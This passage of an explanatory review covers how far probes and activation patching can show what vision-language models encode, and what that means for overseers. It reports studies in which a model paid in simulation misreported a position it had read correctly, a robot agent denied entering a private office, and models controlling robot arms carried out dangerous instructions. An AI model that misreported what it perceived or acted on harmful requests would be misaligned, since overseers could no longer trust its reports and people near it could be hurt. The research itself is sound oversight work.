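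The same group published a second method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It replaces the random directions with features learned by a variant of the sparse autoencoder that treats each head separately. The group tried two ways of choosing heads. One again measures how strongly text patches activate a head's features. The other needs no added text and measures clarity, which is how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. A feature for lettering has low clarity because it activates on shop fronts, book covers and watermarks that have little else in common, whereas a feature for Siamese cats activates on pictures that look alike. Heads whose features have low clarity are therefore likely to carry information about text.

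The table shows their results as average accuracy over the five sizes of CLIP. The first three attacked collections consist mainly of images of objects with sticky notes. For the last, an image-editing model added words to the images, for example as neon signs or billboards.

| Repair | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
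| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Clarity, only when triggered | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The largest single gain was 46.9 points. Choosing heads by clarity lowered scores by an average of one point, but the largest model lost 3.3. Suppressing a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures (last row) cut the largest model's loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection.

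The group's second paper also tests whether the effect is specific to the chosen heads. For each model, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of heads, each as large as the set chosen by clarity. On average, this lowered accuracy on attacked pictures in three of the five models, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 12 points. In the largest model, though, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen one.

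Other checks show that the name "text head" is only loosely accurate. Scrambled, unreadable letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, so the heads respond to the look of writing rather than its meaning. In the smallest model, a blank or solid strip along the edge of the picture identified the important heads about as well as text did, which suggests that some of these heads respond to borders in general. In the larger of two models tested, a simple gradient calculation that didn't use the learned features ranked the heads as well as clarity did, so the features did not improve the ranking there.

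### Inside a larger model

Results with the encoder inside a VLM matter more to an overseer than the result on CLIP alone. Hufe and colleagues warned that their repair might not carry over to VLMs, because it protects only the class token and many VLMs pass all the patch tokens to the language model. In the ECCV paper, Liu and colleagues tested this on seven VLMs from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. They found text heads in each model's own encoder, zeroed those heads' output for every patch, and then had the models answer multiple-choice questions about pictures containing misleading words.

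Overall accuracy rose by between 0.01 and 1.73 points. These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to the attacks, although the paper's abstract calls them substantial. In the group's second paper, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 94.6% of questions correctly on clean images and 49.9% on the easiest set of attacked images. The repair raised the second figure to 52.3%, recovering about a twentieth of the loss.

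Even some of that small gain may have little to do with text. Liu and colleagues compared the selected heads in the same Gemma model with one random set of equal size. The random set did just as well on the easy and medium questions, and the selected heads did better only on the hard ones, by 28 answers out of 3,166. The repair had a small effect in Qwen3-VL that was very unlikely to be chance, and no effect in InternVL. The researchers therefore do not claim that their choice of heads is better than a random one in VLMs.

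It is unclear why so little of the repair survives. Protecting only the class token can't be the whole explanation, since this version acted on every patch. Developers usually train VLMs to read documents and signs, so information about words may be spread over many more heads than in CLIP, and the language model may be able to reconstruct a word from what remains. Either way, a component that controls a behaviour in an encoder may have little effect on it once other trained parts can do the same job.

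A complete repair might be undesirable in an agent anyway, because robots need to read things like the label on a soup can or the sign on a hospital door. Liu and colleagues don't measure the loss of reading ability in their second paper. Their triggered version wouldn't solve the problem, because accurate text would also set off the trigger. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an alternative, an encoder that can be instructed in writing to represent either the text or the object. Instructing it to ignore text made it more robust to typographic attacks. This approach preserves both abilities, but something outside the encoder has to decide which words in a scene are relevant.

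VLMs now interpret screenshots for computer-use agents and camera images for robots. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested VLMs with instructions presented as images and found that vulnerability differed substantially between models. They conclude that no single defence will suit all of them, so an overseer can't assume that a result for one agent's VLM applies to another's. Attack success rates on separate images also don't show how often an attack would change the outcome of a closed-loop rollout.

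### Patterns that people cannot see

A person can see a misleading label on an apple, but other attacks change the classifier's answer by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these altered images, known as adversarial examples, arise at least partly because models use real patterns in the data that people cannot perceive. Many researchers had previously regarded them as exposing flaws that better models would not have.

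Their definition of a feature is broader than the one used so far: any function f that computes a number from an image x. Let the correct answer y be +1 for soup and −1 for paint. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the answer:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst permitted change δ to the pixels:

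E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the shape of the picture on the label agrees with the answer by 0.8 on average, and small pixel changes can lower this by 0.1. The shape is a robust feature because the agreement stays at 0.7 or above. A faint printing texture might agree by 0.3, but if small changes can lower that by 0.5, an attacker can bring it to −0.2, so that the texture points to the wrong tin. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the model learns to use both features.

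To show that such fragile patterns exist in real data, the researchers altered pictures imperceptibly until a standard classifier gave a chosen wrong answer, then labelled each picture with that answer. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. Yet a new classifier trained only on this set did well on unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats.

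They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept only the features used by a classifier trained to withstand attacks. Standard training on that set produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly robust. A set built the same way from an ordinary classifier gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. The fragility therefore depends on the patterns in the data as well as on the network.

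This is a serious problem for any list of nameable features. An overseer might inspect an encoder, find features for cans, labels and baskets, and conclude that these explain its answers. But the encoder may also use patterns that nobody has a name for or would recognise in the images that activate them most strongly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which force explanations into human terms can hide what the model uses. In their view, developers must change how they train the model to get explanations that are both understandable and faithful.

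### Objections and a rival explanation

In 2019 the journal *Distill* published several responses. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the altered pictures contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He calculated that these traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version of the mislabelling experiment with random wrong labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this but cited a second version, in which every dog, for example, received the same wrong label. Because the visible features in that version were consistently matched with the wrong label, leakage would have lowered accuracy on real pictures, but the classifier still did well.

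Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not depend on any useful pattern. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was consistent with their claim that useful invisible patterns cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing other flaws won't remove it. That narrower claim has held up well. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the findings.

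A more recent explanation starts from superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions of such features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, then the reading for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ_(i≠j) aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the soup-can direction by 0.1. An image alteration that raises each feature by only 0.05 raises the soup-can reading by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though there is no can in the picture.

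Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between features to predict which alterations would work as attacks in an artificial task. Their predictions closely matched the alterations that an attack algorithm found. When the network had enough dimensions to keep its features apart, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

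The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. When Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer of a ten-category classifier to two dimensions, the overlaps predicted the pattern of attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary, so the invisible patterns described in 2019 could also be a cause.

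The two explanations have different consequences for an overseer. If the cause is invisible patterns, a list of readable features is incomplete. If the cause is superposition, the list might be complete, but an attacker can activate a genuine soup-can feature when there is no soup can, and a monitor that relies on this feature would make the same mistake as the model. Training against attacks may help in both cases. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, more accurately after such training, which is an indirect sign of less superposition. But the training takes a lot of compute and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

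## Experiments on models that answer against the image

Some VLMs answer "yellow" when shown a picture of a blue banana and asked what colour it is. The network may never have encoded the blue, or it may have encoded it but answered from what it learned about bananas in training. The difference matters because an overseer can use activations to correct a model's answer only if they contain information that the answer leaves out.

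Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in an altered colour, each paired with a picture of the object in its usual colour. They concluded that the models detect the altered colour but fail to use it in their answers.

### Following "blue" and "yellow" through the layers

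A VLM's last step turns the activation at the final position of the prompt into a score, called a logit, for every token it could output next. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, to see which word the model would favour if it skipped the remaining layers. The score for a word w at layer ℓ is

s_ℓ(w) = LN(h_ℓ) · u_w

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer, LN is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step, and u_w holds the output weights for w. For each picture, the researchers compared the scores for "blue" and "yellow", using the highest-scoring of six ways to write each word.

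On average, "blue" took a stable lead between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. An early lead did not make a model more reliable. "Blue" took the lead at similar depths in LLaVA-OneVision (60%) and InternVL2 (66%), but it was still ahead at the last layer for 96% of pictures in LLaVA-OneVision and only 58% in InternVL2.

This readout only loosely matches what some models write. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the word for the visible colour ranked between 69th and 559th among possible next tokens, so these models probably begin their answers with another word. In a later experiment in the same paper, InternVL2 named the visible colour in 83.6% of pictures before any intervention. Some cases scored as failures with this readout may therefore have been correct answers.

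### Blue in the activations, yellow in the answer

The researchers tested whether a model represented the blue more weakly when it answered "yellow". They measured the distance between the model's activations for the blue banana and for the yellow one. The average distance in successful cases was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average in failures. Six of the ten models showed no reliable difference.

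They also trained linear probes to detect the altered colour and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tenth of the way through the network, the AUC was already above 0.86 in all seven smaller models. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures where "blue" won and those where "yellow" won. Across 3,451 combinations of model and picture, the strength of the encoding predicted success with an AUC of only 0.528.

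The paper's main comparison is between models. Across the seven smaller ones, success rate had a correlation of 0.847 with the gap between the two final scores and 0.198 with encoding strength. The higher correlation is less informative than it looks. A model succeeds on a picture when "blue" outscores "yellow" at the last layer, and the gap is the difference between those scores, so we would expect the gap and the success rate to rise together. Seven models is also a small sample. The near-chance result on individual pictures is better evidence that encoding strength does not decide the answer.

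It is less certain that the probes detected blue itself. They might have detected something that accompanies it, such as traces of image editing, which could also distinguish an altered picture from an ordinary one. The researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test more directly whether a model encodes the attribute.

### Why patching one position fails

The researchers next used activation patching. They ran a model on the yellow banana, saved its activations at about the layer where "blue" usually takes the lead, and inserted them into a run on the blue banana. They did this with 100 pairs of pictures in each of nine models. Replacing the activations at every position changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the visible colour to the object's usual colour. Replacing only those at the last position, a common method in language-model research, changed 0%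 to 1%.

The image occupies many token positions, often hundreds, and at this depth they still hold most of the colour information. If a researcher replaces only the last position, later layers can still copy "blue" from the untouched image tokens. Replacing the image tokens alone had almost the full effect in most models and exactly the full effect in the three largest. Replacing the text tokens alone changed at most 2% of answers.

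This comparison between positions is more informative than the result of replacing them all. Replacing every position leaves the later layers with almost nothing from the blue-banana run, so they were bound to behave much as they did for the yellow banana. The patches also turned right answers into wrong ones, so they show that the image tokens carry the colour when the model answers correctly, but they do not show what goes wrong when it calls a blue banana yellow.

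A researcher using the usual language-model method would have concluded that these layers don't matter. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, may have made this kind of mistake. Three VLMs answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68% to 91% of their errors, the right answer was the top word in the logit lens at some middle layer. Patching whole layers changed almost no answers, so Zhang concluded that the encoded answer has no causal role in the output, or at least none that standard patching can detect.

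But Zhang patched one position at a time. The inserted activations also came from pictures for which the model's wrong answer would have been right, so there was little reason to expect them to correct it. The readout may instead reflect a tendency of the middle layers to favor "yes" whatever the picture shows. When a model wrongly answered "no", "yes" was the top word in those layers at least 95% of the time, but when it wrongly answered "yes", "no" was the top word less than 5% of the time.

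### The three-legged ostrich

Counting errors show when the last position starts to matter. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

The researchers trained a small classifier at each layer to predict the count from the activation at the last position of the prompt. In 49.8% of the errors where the model gave the familiar number, a classifier at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half. This figure includes only layers where the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new examples. For the version with 7 billion parameters, it was 62.5%. So in a large share of these errors, the true count was clearly readable partway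 through the network. In the rest, the model may not have detected the extra leg, or the classifier may have missed it.

They then inserted the last-position activation from the run on the edited ostrich into the run on the ordinary one. This had very little effect in the early and middle layers. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift towards the edited count rose from 0.067 to 0.223 logits, almost entirely because of that layer's attention step. This fits the banana result, since patching the last position can only work once attention has brought the relevant information there.

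The shift reached 0.301 logits at the final layer, which is the full average difference between the model's outputs for the two pictures. This raises the odds of "three" against "two" by only about a third, so the extra leg barely affected the output even though it was often readable inside the network.

### Strengthening a signal that the model neglects

None of these patches corrected a wrong answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried steering, either by adding the average difference between activations for altered and ordinary pictures or by adjusting features found with a sparse autoencoder. The best gain was 3.8 percentage points, and more than two-thirds of the errors remained in each of the three models they steered. Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, it barely helped at the layer where "blue" becomes the leading answer, so the layer where a conflict becomes visible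 may be a poor place to intervene.

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked VLMs which of two objects was closer to the camera. In ordinary photographs the closer object usually appears larger and lower in the frame, but these cues are spurious. A large sofa at the back of a room, for example, can look bigger than a mug on the table in front. The researchers rendered scenes in which one of the cues pointed to the wrong object. Accuracy fell sharply in all eleven models, and in most of them misleading vertical position reduced accuracy more than misleading size.

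They trained a linear probe on scenes in which neither cue predicted depth. If c_A and c_B are the average activations of the image tokens covering objects A and B, and v is the direction that the probe learned, the reading is

z = v · (c_A − c_B)

and a positive z means that A is closer. On scenes with a misleading height, this reading was right 99.0% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose answers were right 42.8% of the time. On real photographs of the same kind, the reading was right 82.6% of the time. Replacing the photograph with a grey image cut that to 40.3%, so the probe was not merely relying on which objects the question named.

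The researchers then amplified the reading. When z was positive, they added a multiple of v to A's tokens and subtracted it from B's, and when z was negative, they did the reverse. This does not require knowing the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B on rendered scenes.

| Version | Misleading size | Misleading height | Cues correct |
|---|---|---|---|
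| Unmodified | 50.2 | 42.8 | 94.4 |
| Instructed to ignore the cues | 45.6 | 36.0 | 91.0 |
| Given a separate depth map | 48.6 | 51.8 | 88.8 |
| Random direction amplified | 51.6 | 41.5 | 94.6 |
| Depth reading amplified | 90.8 | 71.4 | 99.6 |

This is the strongest evidence among these studies that a VLM can hold a correct representation and fail to use it. The information was decodable, amplifying it corrected many answers, and the effect was specific to its direction. Reversing the direction shifted the answers the opposite way.

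The results did not carry over well to real photographs, though. On photographs with a misleading height, the same model improved only from 75.0% to 80.6%. Two Gemma 4 models became less accurate on real photographs, and the smaller one made many of its new errors when the probe's reading was correct. This suggests that a model's later layers do not always use a direction that a probe can read.

### Parts of an answer

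Many decisions an overseer cares about depend on several facts, unlike a question about the colour of a banana, and a probe might find those facts in a model that hasn't combined them. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed VLMs grids of cards, each describing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility with other items. When there were eight cards, the model had to choose the only three that satisfied every rule.

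Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters read every single card correctly, but chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters answered every factual question about the grid correctly in 362 of 400 cases, but chose a valid set in only 5.8% of those, so misreading the full grid does not explain such failures. Finding the right cards was not the main difficulty either, since four models gave the correct labels between 66% and 98% of the time when the three target items were described to them.

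The researchers trained two kinds of probe on activations from just before the model began to answer. One predicted whether a given item belonged to the solution, and its AUC on the eight-card grids was 0.685 to 0.729, depending on the model. The other predicted whether the model was about to answer correctly, and its AUC was only 0.521 to 0.611.

Dai and colleagues do not claim that the models had found the solution and then failed to state it. A probe can use information that the model itself does not use successfully, and separate guesses about each item may not form a set that fits the budget. For example, an item that is cheap, light and compatible with many others is more likely to be in the solution, and a probe could detect this in a network that had never checked any combination of items.

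They also tested patching. They made one card outside the solution look attractive and selected cases where this turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With four cards, inserting activations from the unchanged grid at the first layer of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model restored a valid answer in 96% of cases, while activations from an unrelated grid never did. Inserting activations that early is nearly the same as giving the model the original grid.

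Replacing only the text tokens did not help in the earliest layers, but it did about two-thirds of the way through the network, which suggests that information from the image had reached the text tokens by then. Replacing every position in the prompt still restored 88% of answers at that depth, but only 3% three layers later. An overseer who wanted to correct such an error by patching would have to do it before that later layer.

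### Answers that do not depend on the picture

A VLM can also answer correctly without using the image. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Depending on the model, between 29% and 48% of answers stayed the same at every step, averaged over the benchmarks. On RePOPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, one model's overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were 93.3% correct. Some of these answers may have relied on coarse shapes that survived much of the blurring, but a good score on such a benchmark is still weak evidence that a model uses visual detail.

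In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to use a model's activations while the picture was present to detect answers that did not rely on the picture. Nobody can observe this reliance directly, so they used a proxy. They removed the picture and labelled the original answer a mirage if the model repeated it in similar words, or a non-mirage if the model said it could not answer. They left out the cases in between.

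This label can be wrong. A model asked about an ordinary yellow banana might say "yellow" without the picture because bananas are usually yellow, and "yellow" with the picture because it registered the colour. Under the proxy, that answer counts as a mirage. But the proxy shows only that the model didn't need the picture to answer, not that it ignored the picture.

Probes can also pick up on the topic or wording of a question. To limit this, the researchers had a language model rephrase each question four ways, and kept only the questions for which some versions produced a mirage and others did not. On questions about medical scans, linear probes trained on pairs of these versions were 75% accurate for one VLM and 72% for another, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only text reached 62% and 59%. The activations seem to contain some information about mirages beyond the wording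 of the question, but too little for an overseer to rely on when judging a single answer.

Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the picture, reached 97% and 96%. This result is partly circular. The researchers usually averaged the activations over the words of the response, and for a non-mirage, one of the two responses was by definition a statement that the model could not answer. The probe may have learned to detect that the two responses differed, which is how the researchers defined the label.

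Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages come in two forms, one in which the model answers from the text alone and one in which it builds a false visual representation. Testing this would require interventions like those in the depth study.

### From "decodable" to "the model knew"

Saying that a model knew the banana was blue is a stronger claim than saying that someone could train a classifier to detect the color from the model's activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of text-only language models, counts an answer as encoded only if a probe recovers it, the same probe gives the opposite result on a minimally changed question with the opposite answer, and control directions do no better than chance. Even when all three conditions hold, the paper claims only a gap between activations and output, not human-like understanding.

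Meeting that standard still doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *From Perception to Integration*, Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026) trained probes for simple visual judgements, such as which side of a picture had more dots. The probes could still decode some of the answers in late layers, where swapping the image tokens' activations no longer had a consistent effect on the output. A probe at such a layer may be reading information that remains from earlier layers but that nothing later in the network uses.

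Xu and colleagues also asked a harder question that combined several of these judgements. Without written reasoning, four VLMs answered it correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and probes could not consistently decode the answer either. The answer became decodable as the models wrote out their reasoning, and the share of picture pairs with both answers correct rose from 21.0% to 61.8%. The models worked out the answer during the reasoning, rather than having it beforehand and not reporting it.

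Some errors begin in the visual representation. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined cases where VLMs wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether an object had some attribute. The effect of the image explained these errors better than the models' tendency to say "yes" without an image. A probe that accurately read the model's representation in such a case would give the same wrong answer.

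A probe's failure to find a concept also does not show that the model missed it. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports that a VLM correctly answered questions about some concepts that no linear probe could decode from its averaged image tokens. Several of these concepts described small areas, such as a person's hair or skin, so averaging over the whole picture may have diluted the information.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined attention maps and found that the deeper layers of VLMs attend strongly to the relevant part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that part improved accuracy. But attention doesn't show whether the model represents that part correctly, since a model could attend to the banana and still represent it as yellow.

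Activations separate altered pictures, such as the blue banana, from ordinary ones about equally well whether the model answers correctly or not. When it answers correctly, the image tokens carry the colour that the answer depends on. This suggests that many of the wrong answers arise after the model has encoded the colour. The depth study has better controls and supports the same inference for a different property. For problems that combine several facts, the evidence suggests the opposite, because models often encode the individual facts but not the solution.

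### Comparing a probe with the model's answer

An overseer could run a probe alongside a VLM and check any answer on which the two disagree. How strongly a disagreement suggests that the VLM is wrong depends on how accurate each is on that kind of picture. In Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes with misleading height, the probe was right 99.0% of the time and the model 42.8%, so the overseer should nearly always believe the probe when they disagree. On the corresponding real photographs, the figures were 82.6% and 75.0%. If the probe's errors were independent of the model's, the probe would be right in only about 61% of disagreements. On real photographs without misleading cues, the model's accuracy rose to 89.2%, and it might well be more reliable than the probe there.

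A disagreement between the probe and the answer is therefore a good reason to check again, but not to overwrite the answer automatically. It also doesn't show that the model meant to mislead, since none of these experiments gave the model an incentive to misreport. An overseer also can't probe for a fact unless someone thought to train a probe for it.

Probes may be more useful for choosing a remedy, since a wrong answer alone doesn't show which one to try. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used VLMs' activations to predict, before the model answered, whether it would fail to recognise the thing in a picture or would recognise it but get a fact about it wrong. They then applied a matching remedy, such as repairing the image, helping the model recognise the object or supplying factual evidence, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Part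 of that gain must come from the extra information, and the probes were weak at telling whether a model lacked a fact or failed to recall it.

Sometimes an overseer can find the mismatch without access to activations. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. The models almost always gave a single answer. When told to list the visible candidates first, GPT-5.4-mini still gave a single answer 55% of the time, often after listing several cars, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 10% of the time. An overseer can easily compare such a list with the final answer. A probe is most useful when the list omits something the network encoded.

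## Behavioural tests of what models report and do after seeing

The VLMs that called a blue banana yellow were given no reason to misreport its colour. In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) gave four small open VLMs such a reason. Experiments like this measure only behaviour, so they cannot show how a model arrives at a false report. They can still identify what an account of the model's internals would have to explain, and good controls can rule out some explanations.

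### Paid to be three units off

Each picture shows an axis numbered from 0 to 20, with a red circle above one of the numbers and a few other shapes elsewhere. The prompt tells the model that it is advising a client who cannot see the picture and will move to whatever number the model reports. In one version, a simulated payment to the model is highest if the client ends up at the circle. In another, it is highest if the client ends up exactly three units to one side. For example, if the circle is at 9 and the payment favours the right side, the model earns most by reporting 12. Hasani Balyani calls this kind of misreport "shading".

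The model received each scene as a picture, as a sentence stating the circle's position, or both. The table shows how many of 120 reports exactly matched the shifted number. The last column shows the results when a plain instruction to report the position plus or minus three replaced the payment.

| Model | Text | Text and image | Image | Image, plain instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 120 | 120 | 87 | 120 |
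| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 120 | 120 | 115 | 120 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 21 | 6 | 19 |
| InternVL3 2B | 120 | 120 | 28 | 44 |

The controls make it unlikely that Qwen2.5-VL 3B missed the paid number because it misread the axis. In a separate conversation that did not mention payment, the model gave the circle's position correctly for all 120 pictures. It was also right every time when the payment rewarded accuracy. Its answers under the plain instruction show that it could do the arithmetic from the picture. Adding the position as text restored all 120 shaded reports, so neither the presence of a picture nor the longer prompt explains the drop.

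The other models provide less evidence. Gemma read 75 of the 120 pictures correctly and InternVL3 read 68% correctly, so misreading could explain much of the difference between their text and image results. For the larger Qwen model, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The case for an effect beyond misreading therefore depends mainly on one model with 3 billion parameters.

Even that model was not reliably more truthful with images. Of its 33 reports that missed the paid number, 20 gave the true position and 13 were wrong in another way, usually by overshooting. The average shift was about the same for text and images, so measuring only averages would have missed the difference.

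A correct answer in a separate conversation shows that the model can read the axis, but not that it did so when the prompt offered a payment. Hasani Balyani therefore asked for the reading and the report in the same answer. When Qwen2.5-VL 3B wrote its reading first, it read all 120 pictures correctly and shaded 117 reports. When it had to report first, it still read 118 pictures correctly, but only 55 of those reports gave the paid number, compared with 94 when the same scenes were given as text.

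Asking for the reading first made this model shade its reports more consistently, but it also made the shading easy to catch. An overseer who sees a reading of 9 next to a report of 12 can detect this without access to the model's activations. This check would fail if a model also falsified the reading.

### Why shading does not show intent

Hasani Balyani makes no claim about intent. The prompt says that the payments are simulated, and a sentence saying that the model earns most for 12 may work as an indirect instruction to answer 12. Across five paraphrases of the payment sentence, Qwen2.5-VL 3B shaded anywhere from 7 to all 120 of its text reports. This fits the interpretation, since a stable desire for the payment would presumably not depend so much on phrasing.

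A report of the true position isn't evidence of honesty either, since it may be a failed attempt to shade. The models also responded little to the client's interests. Three of the four still shaded every text report when the prompt added that the client wanted the true position.

Qwen2.5-VL 3B applied a plain instruction to a position it had read from the picture, and it did equally well with an unpaid goal stating where the client should end up. Hasani Balyani does not know why the payment caused difficulty when these similar requests did not, and someone studying the model's internals would have to explain it. Activation patching could test whether the report draws on the image tokens or on the written reading, and outside researchers could run the experiment because the model's weights are public.

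### When text contradicts the picture

Text can also change a report without offering a reward. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, selected 920 questions about pictures that all eleven of their VLMs had answered correctly. They then kept the pictures the same and sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer, for example by repeating it or by claiming expertise in image analysis. After one such message, average accuracy fell to 51.7%, with individual models ranging from 16.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 84.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

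Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, asked whether it matters when the model sees the false text. They used 499 pictures that defy common sense, each with a sentence supporting the common-sense answer. When GPT-5.1 saw the picture and the sentence together, it scored 7.9%, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the picture. In a two-step version, the model first described the picture without seeing the sentence. A second call compared the description with the sentence and gave an answer, and the score rose to 84.2%.

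GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% with the same two steps but the sentence visible from the start. Most of the gain therefore came from the two-step procedure, which included an instruction for the second call to favour a confident description over the text. Hiding the sentence added another 20.5 points.

The size of the problem depended heavily on which model wrote the false text. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the sentences in the main experiment. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% without the two-step procedure and 85.0% with it. The procedure also made some models worse. Qwen3-Instruct scored 77.8% when it saw everything together and 68.0% with the two steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.6% with the picture alone but 52.3% with the false sentence added, perhaps because the sentence drew attention to the relevant detail or because that prompt also included an instruction to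 favour the picture.

An overseer can use the same method by asking the agent to describe the scene before giving it any other account of it. This records what the model reports before the other account can influence it. The description may still be wrong, since GPT-5.1's description alone scored only 49.7% on these pictures.

### From text scenarios to robot control

A model that answers questions well may still act badly on what it sees. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the scenarios were written as text, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite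 knowing or suspecting that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues say the models often failed to understand their surroundings, so the knife result may reflect a failure to recognise the danger. The denial is a more direct mismatch between a report and what the agent had registered, although a robot that only suspected it had entered the office should have said it was unsure. They designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figures do not estimate how often these things would happen in ordinary use.

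RoboHarm, a benchmark published in September 2026 by the organisation Robocurve, tests whether models refuse dangerous instructions when they control real robot arms. Its five tasks include putting a can of compressed air on a burner, pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup, and stabbing "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object is a baby doll. The first release covered 300 trials. According to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026), GPT-6 Astra refused on safety grounds twice in 100 trials, while Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 times, always over the doll. The third system, a VLA called MolmoAct2, completed only six tasks, but it had no means of refusing in words and often lacked the skill to do what was asked. The 97% in the headline of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, applies only to Astra.

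The RoboHarm team then compared different ways of presenting the same requests to seven models. The table shows the results from *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) for text and for a simulated copy of the robot.

| How the model received the task | Refused |
|---|---|
| A user asks for instructions in text | 73% |
| Text says the model controls a robot and asks for its plan | 84% |
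| The model writes a program for the robot, without images | 25% |
| The model sees camera images and moves the gripper | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| The model sees camera images and sets the joint angles | 19% |

Poor vision can't be the main reason for the drop. Refusals had already fallen to 25% when the model wrote a program and received no images, and naming the objects for the model that saw camera images did not help. An overseer who inspected only the visual features could therefore miss most of the problem. Tests on the physical robot gave similar results. Six models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they moved the gripper, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the robot.

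The change did not always go in the same direction. The two Claude models agreed to every user's text request about stabbing the doll, but Fable refused in all 20 September trials. Stabbing a doll is harmless in itself, so refusing to do it is a weaker sign of good judgement than refusing to heat a pressurised can.

### What the robot transcripts leave open

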